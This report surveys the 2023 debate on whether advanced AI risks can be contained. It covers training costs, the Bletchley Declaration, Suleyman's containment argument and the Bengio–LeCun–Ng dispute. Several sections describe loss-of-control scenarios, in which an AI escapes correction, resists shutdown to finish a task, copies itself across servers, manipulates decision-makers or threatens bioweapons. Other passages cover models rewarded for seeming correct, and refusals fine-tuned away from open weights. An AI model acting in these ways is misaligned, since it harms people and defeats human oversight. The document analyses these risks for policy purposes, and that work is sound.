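# Can the Risks of Advanced AI Be Contained? What Governments and Researchers Argued in 2023

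## The dispute of 2023 and the terms it used

In 2023 governments, AI companies and researchers argued in public over whether anyone could contain the gravest risks of the most capable AI systems, and whether doing so would require agreement between countries. Some wanted a pause in development, a treaty or an international agency. Others thought such measures would be unworkable, unnecessary or dangerous. In this report, "containment" means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology, the broad sense that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave the word that year.

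Specialists had debated for years whether the risks of advanced AI could be contained. The debate reached heads of government after the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). GPT-4 quickly became a reference point in the dispute when the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

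### Making a frontier model

A language model such as GPT-4 is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. Developers collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet, and the model predicts each next word. After a wrong guess, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This stage, called pre-training, uses nearly all the computation and gives the model most of its core abilities, according to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for its AI summit in autumn 2023. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

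The effort of training a model is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes. A language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25, the figure in the list of large models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI did not publish the corresponding numbers for GPT-4, so Epoch AI used the hardware and the length of the training run to estimate its compute at 2.1 × 10^25, which it labels a low-precision estimate.

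According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, no earlier model had reached 10^25. By June 2025, the group had found more than 30 models that had. The first model above 10^26 in its data was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025.

### Why so few firms could do it

Computation on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. Because chips outlast a single run, the hardware part of that figure counts only the value they lost during the run, assuming a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Buying the same hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million, which a newcomer who wanted to own the machines had to raise first. Renting was possible if a cloud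 company had enough spare chips, but estimates based on public rental prices were, on average, about twice those for hardware a developer owned.

Staff were the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including failed attempts, and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total and electricity for 2% to 6%. Given such costs, the UK government expected in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) that the next frontier models would come from "the few companies with access to the requisite resources".

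Frontier models have continued to get more expensive to develop. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from $40 million in March 2023, that rate would bring the cost to about $500 million in early 2026 and $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the UK summit, similarly puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, although its figure also includes data and labour. Spending by whole companies has grown even faster. Josh You calculated, for Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

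A second trend was rising algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute produces. According to research that the UK government relied on in 2023, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year. So the newest models cost more every year, while any fixed level of ability cost less. Even if only a few developers could build frontier models, governments had to expect others to reach the same level later. This spread of a capability to more people, firms and states is called proliferation.

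The expense of training a model does not protect it once it is finished. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, and can fine-tune it for a tiny fraction of the original cost, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and nobody can recall those copies. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can monitor use and withdraw access. Weights can also be stolen, and the UK government judged in 2023 that developers needed to invest much more in security to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

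### Frontier AI and the two fears

In early November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which fixed the vocabulary. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included specialised systems with harmful capabilities in the term.

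The definition covers different models as the technology advances. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but has long since been surpassed, so a duty that applies to "frontier" models would no longer cover it, even if it were as dangerous as before. The definition is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to compare them. Cottier and colleagues needed something they could count, so they included a model if it was among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of its release.

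The signatories traced the main dangers to "intentional misuse" and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the system does what that person wants. Governments mainly had in mind cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, followed closely by disinformation.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The UK government described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that are cheaper or better at making them, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or risky. Alternatively, a system might act to gain influence and escape correction. It would need both a tendency to do this and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Many experts in 2023 thought either outcome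 very unlikely.

The term "loss of control" still has no settled definition. Bengio and colleagues set a demanding standard, reserving it for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Taken literally, the term also covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, called it "poorly defined to date". Two people can therefore agree that loss of control has happened, or that it never will, and mean different things.

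The fears of misuse and loss of control overlap, since a malicious user could instruct a system to resist shutdown. Preventing misuse depends heavily on who can get hold of a model, so keeping the weights on a company's servers helps. But loss of control could begin inside the company, with a model that nobody outside has used.

### The year in dates

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a pause of at least six months.
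- 30 May: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 7 June: The UK government announces an international summit on AI for the autumn.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2, an open-weight model.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 5 September: Suleyman publishes *The Coming Wave*, a book on containment.
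- 26 October: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presents the UK's assessment of frontier AI, as Landi (2023) reported in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*
- 30 October: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 November: The UK government publishes the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November: Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies endorse joint work on testing new models, in a statement from the UK government (2023).
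- 8 December: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reach a political deal on the AI Act.

### Five questions in one dispute

Most arguments in 2023 for or against treaties, pauses and agencies addressed one of five questions: whether there is a catastrophe to contain, whether one country could contain it, whether rivals would hold back, whether anyone could check that they had, and what people would have to give up for containment.

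The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they could agree to that wording while holding very different views of how likely such harm was. They also called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". A model from one country can be in use in all the others within days, which limits what one country can do alone. But most of the firms able to train a frontier model in 2023 were American, so Congress could regulate most frontier developers by itself.

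The doubt about rivals is known as the race argument, which is that no developer or state will hold back because its rivals would then overtake it. The UK government compared AI companies to polluters, who do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause, and noted that a company that commits alone to strict standards may put itself at a disadvantage. It saw a similar collective action problem among countries.

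Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. A training run on GPT-4's scale needs a great many chips operating for a long time, which an inspector could look for. Running a downloaded model on a private machine leaves an inspector almost nothing to find, and the UK government expected such use to go undetected.

The drawbacks of restricting AI include delays to medicines, tools and productivity gains, and the power that licences and agencies would give to those who run them. Volker Wissing, then Germany's minister for digital affairs, stressed another concern, competitiveness, when he spoke to the broadcaster DW at the summit. "We want the best technology, not the best regulators," he said in DW's *AI* (2023).

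Advocates of a treaty have to show that the danger is real, that national law will not suffice, that rivals would comply, that inspectors could catch those who did not, and that the treaty's benefits would justify its burdens. Opponents need to refute only one of these claims. But the claims affect one another. States are more willing to hold back when they can check on their rivals, so good verification weakens the argument that rivals would race ahead. Similarly, a measure that imposes few burdens can be worth taking even if the danger is probably not real.

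People who disagreed in 2023 were often answering different questions from this list. Three who attended the Bletchley summit show how.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, supported international treaties on the technology. He had signed the pause letter in March, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. At the summit he told DW that the models due in 2024 might already be very dangerous, and that companies should have to demonstrate a model's safety before building it. His argument is about the size of the danger and who should carry the burden of proof, so someone can accept it and still doubt that a company in another country would submit to the same test.

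Elon Musk, who had also signed the pause letter, agreed with Bengio about the danger and called AI "one of the biggest dangers to humanity". But he was not sure that "people can actually control such a thing", and thought they might at best guide it in a good direction. He also mentioned a worry that governments would make rules before they knew what to do. If Musk was right about control, a rule that demands proof of safety might be impossible for any developer to satisfy, and it would then work as a ban.

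Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay written after the summit, that AI brings a number of largely separate problems, from disinformation to easier access to bioweapons, and that each can be managed with its own remedy. For people with his outlook, there is "no single such thing as AI safety", and so no single catastrophe that a treaty would need to contain. He drew on the history of cybersecurity, where a decade or two earlier governments had prepared in good faith for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. Martin considered Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, more optimistic than himself, but thought even the wildest optimist would concede that existential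 risk needs some monitoring. His disagreement with Bengio is therefore largely about how much of a limited effort should go to that risk.

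## What it means to contain a technology

People who argued about containing AI in 2023 often had different aims. One might want to keep a particular system under control, and another to keep the United States ahead of China. Suleyman, who by then had left DeepMind and was running Inflection AI, gave the broadest account. He used "containment" for several aims at once, which explains some of the apparent contradictions in what he said.

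### Suleyman's argument

*The Coming Wave*, which Suleyman wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, describes a "wave" of new technology centred on AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms). The book defines containment as a range of abilities, from monitoring a technology to shutting it down. A government might, for example, be able to track every large training run but not stop one. The definition does not specify how much containment a society needs.

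In *The Coming Wave*, the "containment problem" is the tendency of technologies to spread widely and have effects that nobody can predict or control. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record speech and help blind people. He was appalled when people wanted it for music, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Such surprises matter more when the technology is more powerful.

Suleyman and Bhaskar think AI is especially hard to contain because it has uses in almost every field, improves very quickly, lets a few people do damage on a large scale, and can increasingly act without human direction. But they do not want to give it up, because they think societies that stop developing technology stagnate and tend to collapse. They also fear that governments would try to prevent a catastrophe by watching everyone all the time. They hope for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and that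 kind of surveillance state.

The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". The first chapter ends with the claim that containment looks impossible but has to be possible "for all our sakes".

These claims don't contradict each other, because "for all our sakes" shows that "must" expresses a need, which is not evidence that containment is possible. The claim of impossibility is also weaker than the chapter title suggests. Later in the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containing the wave is "not possible in our current world", which leaves room for containment in a world with different laws and incentives. They propose ten steps for getting there. But governments and companies would have to take those steps under their present incentives, which are a large part of why Suleyman and Bhaskar thought containment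 impossible.

In an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), Lily Jamali asked Suleyman whether he was arguing for containment while also arguing that it was, to some extent, impossible. "Yes, exactly," he replied. That same month, Fortune (2023) quoted him dismissing the fear that governments would be unable to regulate AI: "We're totally going to be able to regulate it."

The book treats regulation as necessary for containment but not sufficient, so these remarks are compatible. Still, Suleyman's examples show that he was using more than one standard of containment. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he cited today's very safe aircraft as a case of successful containment, which he credited to strict licensing. But the book lists planes among the inventions that spread widely. Whether aircraft count as contained depends on whether the goal was to limit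 their danger or their spread.

### Five aims under one word

For an engineer, containing an AI system usually means limiting what it can reach and do, and keeping a working off switch. In a discussion at CFR, an American foreign policy institute, Suleyman argued for tight restrictions of this kind on how much AI systems can do on their own. Containing one system does not contain others, since a company could lock down its own model completely while a competitor released an equally capable one with no limits.

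Containment can also mean keeping model weights and know-how from spreading. Suleyman warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that openly releasing future models could put "massively chaotic destabilising tools in the hands of absolutely everybody". But withholding a model's weights does not stop others from catching up. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself, yet developers had trained dozens of models on a similar scale by mid-2025.

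Those who wanted a pause or a cap hoped to slow frontier AI development, but that would leave less advanced AI free to spread. Suleyman (2024) acknowledges in *Containment for AI* that the world's nuclear arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s. But Pakistan and North Korea both tested their first nuclear weapons after that decade, so cuts to the largest arsenals did not stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

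A government might instead accept that a capability has spread and try to limit the damage, for example with vaccines, software patches or safety rules. This approach worked in aviation, where licensing made flying safe for passengers, though it did nothing to stop air forces from acquiring bombers.

In foreign policy, "containment" dates from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed containing the Soviet Union. It means holding back a rival state, as the United States has tried to do by controlling chip exports to China. Suleyman rejects this meaning and wants a balance of power "between humans and their tools". Holding back a rival also does not stop the leading state from advancing the technology. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025, *A Cold War Model for AI*), and the United States kept building bombs throughout.

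Some of these aims conflict. A government that wants to hold back a rival has a reason to speed up its own developers, which makes it harder to slow frontier AI development. In a 2024 essay, Suleyman asks for AI to be contained "both in its proliferation and in its negative impacts", so a safe technology that everyone has would meet only one of his two conditions.

### Does technology always spread?

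The claim that containment is impossible rests largely on history. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper, gets easier to use, and ends up everywhere. In a 2024 essay, Suleyman says this of every foundational technology, without the "almost". Europe had one Gutenberg press in the 1440s and around 1,000 presses 50 years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the first eight years, and the world now has about two billion internal combustion engines. Rulers who resisted such changes eventually failed. Queen Elizabeth I tried to protect England's knitting guilds from a new machine, and the Ottoman Empire tried to ban the printing press.

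Part of this argument is true by definition. The book defines a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology, so a list of past waves cannot include any technology that failed to spread. A reviewer in *Raspberry Pi Official Magazine* called the examples cherry-picked. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in their 2024 review "AI's Wave" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, thought professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

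Some of the failures also look more like successes to someone who only wants more time. According to SuperSummary, three hundred years passed between the attempted Ottoman ban on printing and the first press that the authorities in Istanbul approved. The ban didn't keep printing out forever, and the delay was terrible for Ottoman readers, but a fraction of that delay would be enough for a researcher who wants ten more years to work on AI safety.

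Nuclear weapons are the exception that Suleyman discusses most. He told Marketplace that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven. The actual number is nine, which is still very few for a technology from the 1940s. He attributes this limited spread to deliberate policy and to the cost and difficulty of making the weapons. The policy largely stopped the weapons from spreading but did not make the existing ones safe, and Suleyman stresses how close their owners have come to disaster. In 1961 an American bomber carrying a live hydrogen bomb crashed in North Carolina, and only one of the bomb's safety mechanisms survived.

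Chemical weapons are a stronger counterexample than the book allows. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but let states develop and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, banned them altogether, and its members have since destroyed all 72,304 metric tons they had declared, according to the Arms Control Association. That figure excludes any weapons that states concealed, and the think tank CSIS still sees a persistent threat. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* attributes existing restraint to taboos, norms, deterrence and a lack of benefit from using the weapons. The lack of benefit matters most for a comparison with AI, because Suleyman and Bhaskar say that demand drives the spread of technology, and states had little demand for chemical weapons.

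The ban on biological weapons is less reassuring, because the treaty has no verification system. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) calls this its critical weakness. Containment is also getting harder as biology becomes more digital. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, an American defence research centre, points out that genetic sequences, laboratory protocols and automated lab scripts can now travel as data, which the treaty's language does not properly cover.

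Other agreements had narrower aims. In August 1963, according to Stanford University Press' *Excerpt from Introduction for Political Fallout*, the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The three countries continued to test underground. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs, which manufacturers had used in refrigerators.

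Suleyman and Bhaskar call such cases "glimmers of containment", but object that each involved a very specific technology and none stopped a general-purpose one. They are right, and there is no precedent for stopping something as useful as electricity or the computer. But an agreement on frontier AI could limit one expensive activity, such as the largest training runs, without stopping AI altogether, much as the 1963 treaty limited one kind of test. The historical record gives some support for such a limited aim, but very little for trying to recall a useful technology that people already have.

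### Nine questions about a technology

In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) proposes nine questions for judging how easy a technology is to contain. He illustrates them with several technologies but does not score any technology on all nine. The table below applies the questions to nuclear weapons, CFCs and frontier AI. Many of the entries are judgements. The answers for nuclear weapons and CFCs were the same in 2023 and 2026, so each has one column.

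| Question | Nuclear weapons, 2023 and 2026 | CFCs, 2023 and 2026 | Frontier AI, 2023 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it general-purpose or specific? | Specific | Specific | General | General, with more uses |
| Is it moving from atoms to bits? | No | No | Yes, though training needs scarce chips | Yes, though training needs even more chips |
| Are price and complexity falling? | Not by much | Already cheap and simple | Yes for a fixed level of ability, no at the frontier | The same, with a much more expensive frontier |
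| Are there viable alternatives? | Few, for states that rely on deterrence | Yes | Few | Narrower systems for some tasks |
| Can a small force do outsized damage? | Yes, if it can get a weapon | No | Some, with more expected | Yes, with more capable tools |
| Can it act autonomously? | No | No | Very little | Yes, as agents that carry out long tasks |
| Does it give a large strategic advantage? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
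| Does it favour offence or defence? | Offence, though owners use it to deter | Neither | Unclear | Unclear |
| Do resources or engineering limit it? | Yes, very strongly | Only weakly | Yes for training, no for copying | Yes for training at the frontier, no for copying |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one favourable answer can outweigh several unfavourable ones if it bears on the right obstacle. Several answers for nuclear weapons are unfavourable, including the one on strategic advantage, yet few states have these weapons, largely because they are so hard to make. CFCs were cheap and easy to produce, which counts against containment, but industry had safer and cheaper substitutes.

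The kind of obstacle that limits the spread of nuclear weapons applies to frontier AI only while a developer is training a model. In 2023 Suleyman told Marketplace that about 20 organisations could train really powerful models, and he thought that 200 million people might be able to do so within a decade. His forecast was about models of a given strength, which get cheaper to train, not the newest models. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA, argues that much of AI is relatively easy to replicate once somebody has paid to develop it. A limit on chips could therefore delay the next generation of models, but would do little to stop the spread of the previous one.

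The answer on autonomy changed most between 2023 and 2026. When *The Coming Wave* came out, Suleyman told Axios that he saw no "real harm at this stage", and the article noted that chatbots could say alarming things but not do much. Developers now sell agents that use computers and work through long tasks on their own. This makes it more important to confine each system, however widely the technology spreads.

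AI has no substitutes comparable to those that made CFCs easy to give up. A refrigerator maker could switch to another coolant and sell the same product, but a firm that gave up general-purpose models would lose a tool that its competitors used for almost everything.

### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar arrange their proposals as concentric circles, starting with the technology itself and moving outwards to society.

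1. Technical safety: a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, including work on a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: independent checks on AI systems, identity checks on customers and screening of all DNA synthesis.
3. Choke points: the use of bottlenecks, such as advanced chips and cloud computing, to buy time.
4. Makers: critics who help to build the technology and put controls into it from the start.
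5. Businesses: companies with a structure that rewards safety as well as profit.
6. Governments: more technical expertise within the state, licences for developers of the most sophisticated systems, and higher taxes on capital.
7. Alliances: treaties, and a new international body called the AI Audit Authority.
8. Culture: scientists and companies that report their failures openly and think about the consequences before they publish.
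9. Movements: public pressure for containment, with citizens' assemblies as one way to give people a say.
10. Coherence: an effort to make the other nine support one another.

The steps on the list serve several of the five aims. An off switch helps to confine one system, choke points slow development at the frontier, and more caution about publishing slows the spread of know-how. The authors say that no single step is enough. That is reasonable if containment means all five things, but it makes the programme sound more fragile than it is. Choke points can delay advanced development even if no mass movement forms, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, before the book appeared.

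Mitcham and Fuchs called many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They objected in particular to the comparison with Apollo, which was a daunting engineering problem. They thought an international AI safety programme would be more like ending poverty, for which money and technical skill are not enough. They also doubted that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. They were less critical of the steps for governments and alliances, and saw the European Parliament and the US Congress trying to put these into practice.

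Their objection to the Apollo comparison seems too broad. Researchers can make progress on an off switch or a testing method without a worldwide consensus. The objection is stronger against the treaties, since those need agreement from governments that also want the strategic advantage of AI. Suleyman recognized this conflict in the 2023 excerpt, where he wrote of an "unbridgeable gulf" between the desire to rein in the technology and the desire to own it.

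### What Suleyman has said since

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024. The 2025 paperback of *The Coming Wave* has a new afterword, but the book still begins by calling containment impossible and ends with the ten steps.

In November 2025 Suleyman announced that he would lead a new Microsoft team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he promised systems with limited autonomy that would stay under human control and tend to work in particular domains, such as medicine or energy. Under the heading "Containment is necessary", he described containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it care enough about people not to harm them. This sense of containment is much closer to confining a single system than to the programme of his book, although he added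 that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do it, and keep doing it forever. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could.

He went further in January 2026, when the news site LatestLY reported that he wanted the industry to put safety and containment before full alignment. That order makes sense if developers cannot yet tell whether a system's goals are good, because firm limits would reduce the harm if they misjudged those goals. It also makes the quality of the limits more important, since a superintelligent system might find ways around them.

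His main practical answer is to build narrower systems, which he expects to be easier to contain. His leading example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. It solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. The result shows how valuable a medical system could be, but it is weaker evidence that narrow systems can replace general ones, because MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates general-purpose language models.

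Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the idea that a company can build superintelligence and keep it contained. His essay rejects talk of a race, but Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, described Microsoft as joining one, though it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". That December, Suleyman told the BBC that anyone who was not a little afraid was not paying attention (The National, 2025).

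The essay also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and give those systems more freedom, a collective action problem that the UK government pointed out in 2023.

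## Is there a catastrophe to contain?

Suleyman assumed that uncontained AI could do enormous damage. Many other specialists doubted this in 2023, and anyone who shared their doubts had little reason to discuss treaties or pauses.

The best-known warning of 2023 was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In it, hundreds of researchers and public figures declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Suleyman and professors at Chinese universities also signed. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

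The Center kept the statement short because people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks. It therefore leaves out how likely extinction is and how it would happen. Someone who put the chance at 1% over a century could sign it, and so could someone who expected extinction within ten years.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, supplied the missing argument that October. The 24 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

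1. AI systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive within a decade or two.
2. Developers do not know how to make such systems reliably safe.
3. A failure could spread around the world, and people might be unable to undo it.
4. Rules that mostly act after a product has done harm are therefore not enough.

Few critics rejected all four, and they disagreed with one another about which was wrong.

### Are dangerous capabilities near?

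Bengio and colleagues pointed to the speed of recent progress. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. Technology companies had enough cash to make the largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The authors admitted that existing systems lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. They asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next.

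LeCun thought the industry was building the wrong kind of machine to reach human-level intelligence. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he said that language models did not understand the physical world and could not plan anything beyond what their training covered. He compared the amount of data they train on with what a small child takes in. A large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times as much. LeCun concluded that AI would have to reach the level of a cat before that of a person, and that even cat-level AI was very far off.

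The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while a physics textbook summarizes centuries of work in a few megabytes. LeCun's interviewer made a similar point, and LeCun answered that most human knowledge is never written down.

An AI system might not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. It might be very good at breaking into computers, for example, even if it could not load a dishwasher. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without surpassing people at everything, and without having a body if it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

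Misuse requires even less of an AI, since a person supplies the goal and can do the physical work. LeCun responded to this concern by citing a study from the research organisation RAND, which he took to show that current models made it no easier to find a recipe for a bioweapon. He added that future systems were "a different story". On misuse, then, he and Bengio disagreed mainly about when the danger would come and whether secrecy or openness would better protect against it.

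### Could developers keep such systems under control?

In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a revised version of the October paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The revised paper traced the control problem to two features of training. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, and the measure usually misses part of what they want. Training also never covers every situation, so a system can behave well throughout training and then pursue the wrong goal in new circumstances.

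Researchers have produced both failures on a small scale. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 safety report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system was dangerous, but as far as the developers of each could see, they had rewarded what they meant to reward.

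LeCun thought the fear of losing control came from confusing intelligence with the wish to dominate. He told TIME that the smartest people are seldom the ones in charge, and that he had no desire to be anyone's boss. Humans evolved a drive for influence, he argued, because they live in hierarchies. Orangutans are also clever but have no such drive because they are not social animals. AI systems would have whatever goals their makers gave them, and no one would buy a system built with a desire for power.

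The argument Bengio and his co-authors made in October does not depend on AI systems desiring power. Money, influence and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system could seek them for a goal that has nothing to do with power. For example, a system with a long task has a reason to avoid being shut down before finishing it. The orangutan comparison does not answer this point. LeCun's remark about buyers is a stronger reply, because developers have a commercial reason to find and correct disobedient systems. But this helps only if developers notice the problem before the sale, and Bengio and his co-authors doubted that they would.

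LeCun's fallback argument was that well-behaved systems would defeat badly behaved ones: "it's my good AI against your bad AI". Bengio and colleagues also expected AI to help with defence, but they pointed out that people must learn how to make AI safe before they can rely on it to protect them. If all the strongest systems share a flaw, the defending systems have it too.

### Could a failure be global and irreversible?

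Bengio and colleagues noted that computer worms have long copied themselves and avoided detection, and imagined an AI system spreading across servers in the same way. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and exploit weaknesses in the software behind banks, supply chains and armies. In an open conflict, it could threaten to use biological weapons. Competition between companies and between armies could also cause the gradual handover of decisions that the UK government described, even if no AI system plotted it.

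Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, found such scenarios unconvincing. A week after the Statement on AI Risk, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He then sought out people who feared it and asked them how it could happen. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, the 2023 Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he reported that their arguments were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to find and destroy humanity.

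Bengio argued in his FAQ that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible loss is so large. That is a sound reason to insure against a known risk, but it would also justify precautions against the alien attack in Ng's comparison. The October paper offered more than a bare possibility, since companies were visibly working on the abilities its scenario required. Still, the scenario depends on a system carrying out every step "with sufficient skill", and the paper gave no estimate of how likely that was. Its revised version acknowledged a lack of consensus about how exactly extreme risks would arise.

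Ng's complaint about vagueness has held up fairly well. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues still list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. But vague scenarios are a reason for low confidence in any estimate of the risk, including one close to zero.

### Would ordinary rules be enough?

The rules for most products rely partly on remedying harm after it happens. A company that sells a faulty heater, for example, can recall it and compensate the victims. No one could recall an AI system that had escaped human control, and if it caused human extinction, there would be no one left to compensate. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted governments to be ready to intervene before a disaster, with powers over the development of the most capable models. They also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their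 AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI developer Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan answered the Statement on AI Risk on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that AI might one day go rogue, and even that recent progress might have made this more likely, but denied that preventing it should be a global priority. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger depended on a further scientific breakthrough, then harms already happening should come first.

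A person can think that a catastrophe is improbable in the next few years and also that preparing for it would take longer than that, so that dilemma is too simple. The urgency of a danger depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when it might strike. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", published in October, makes this point with climate change, which governments took decades to acknowledge and confront.

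Lazar and colleagues argued more convincingly that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also pointed out that the industry leaders who had signed were asking for regulation that would strengthen their own position. In The Batch, Ng similarly accused some large companies' lobbyists of exaggerating the danger to win licensing rules that would hold back open-source competitors. He also saw financial motives among campaigners and legislators.

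Both sides had commercial interests, since Meta was giving away its models and Ng's fund invested in AI companies. Those interests also do little to explain why academics with nothing to sell signed. But suspicion about commercial motives matters when designing rules, whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction.

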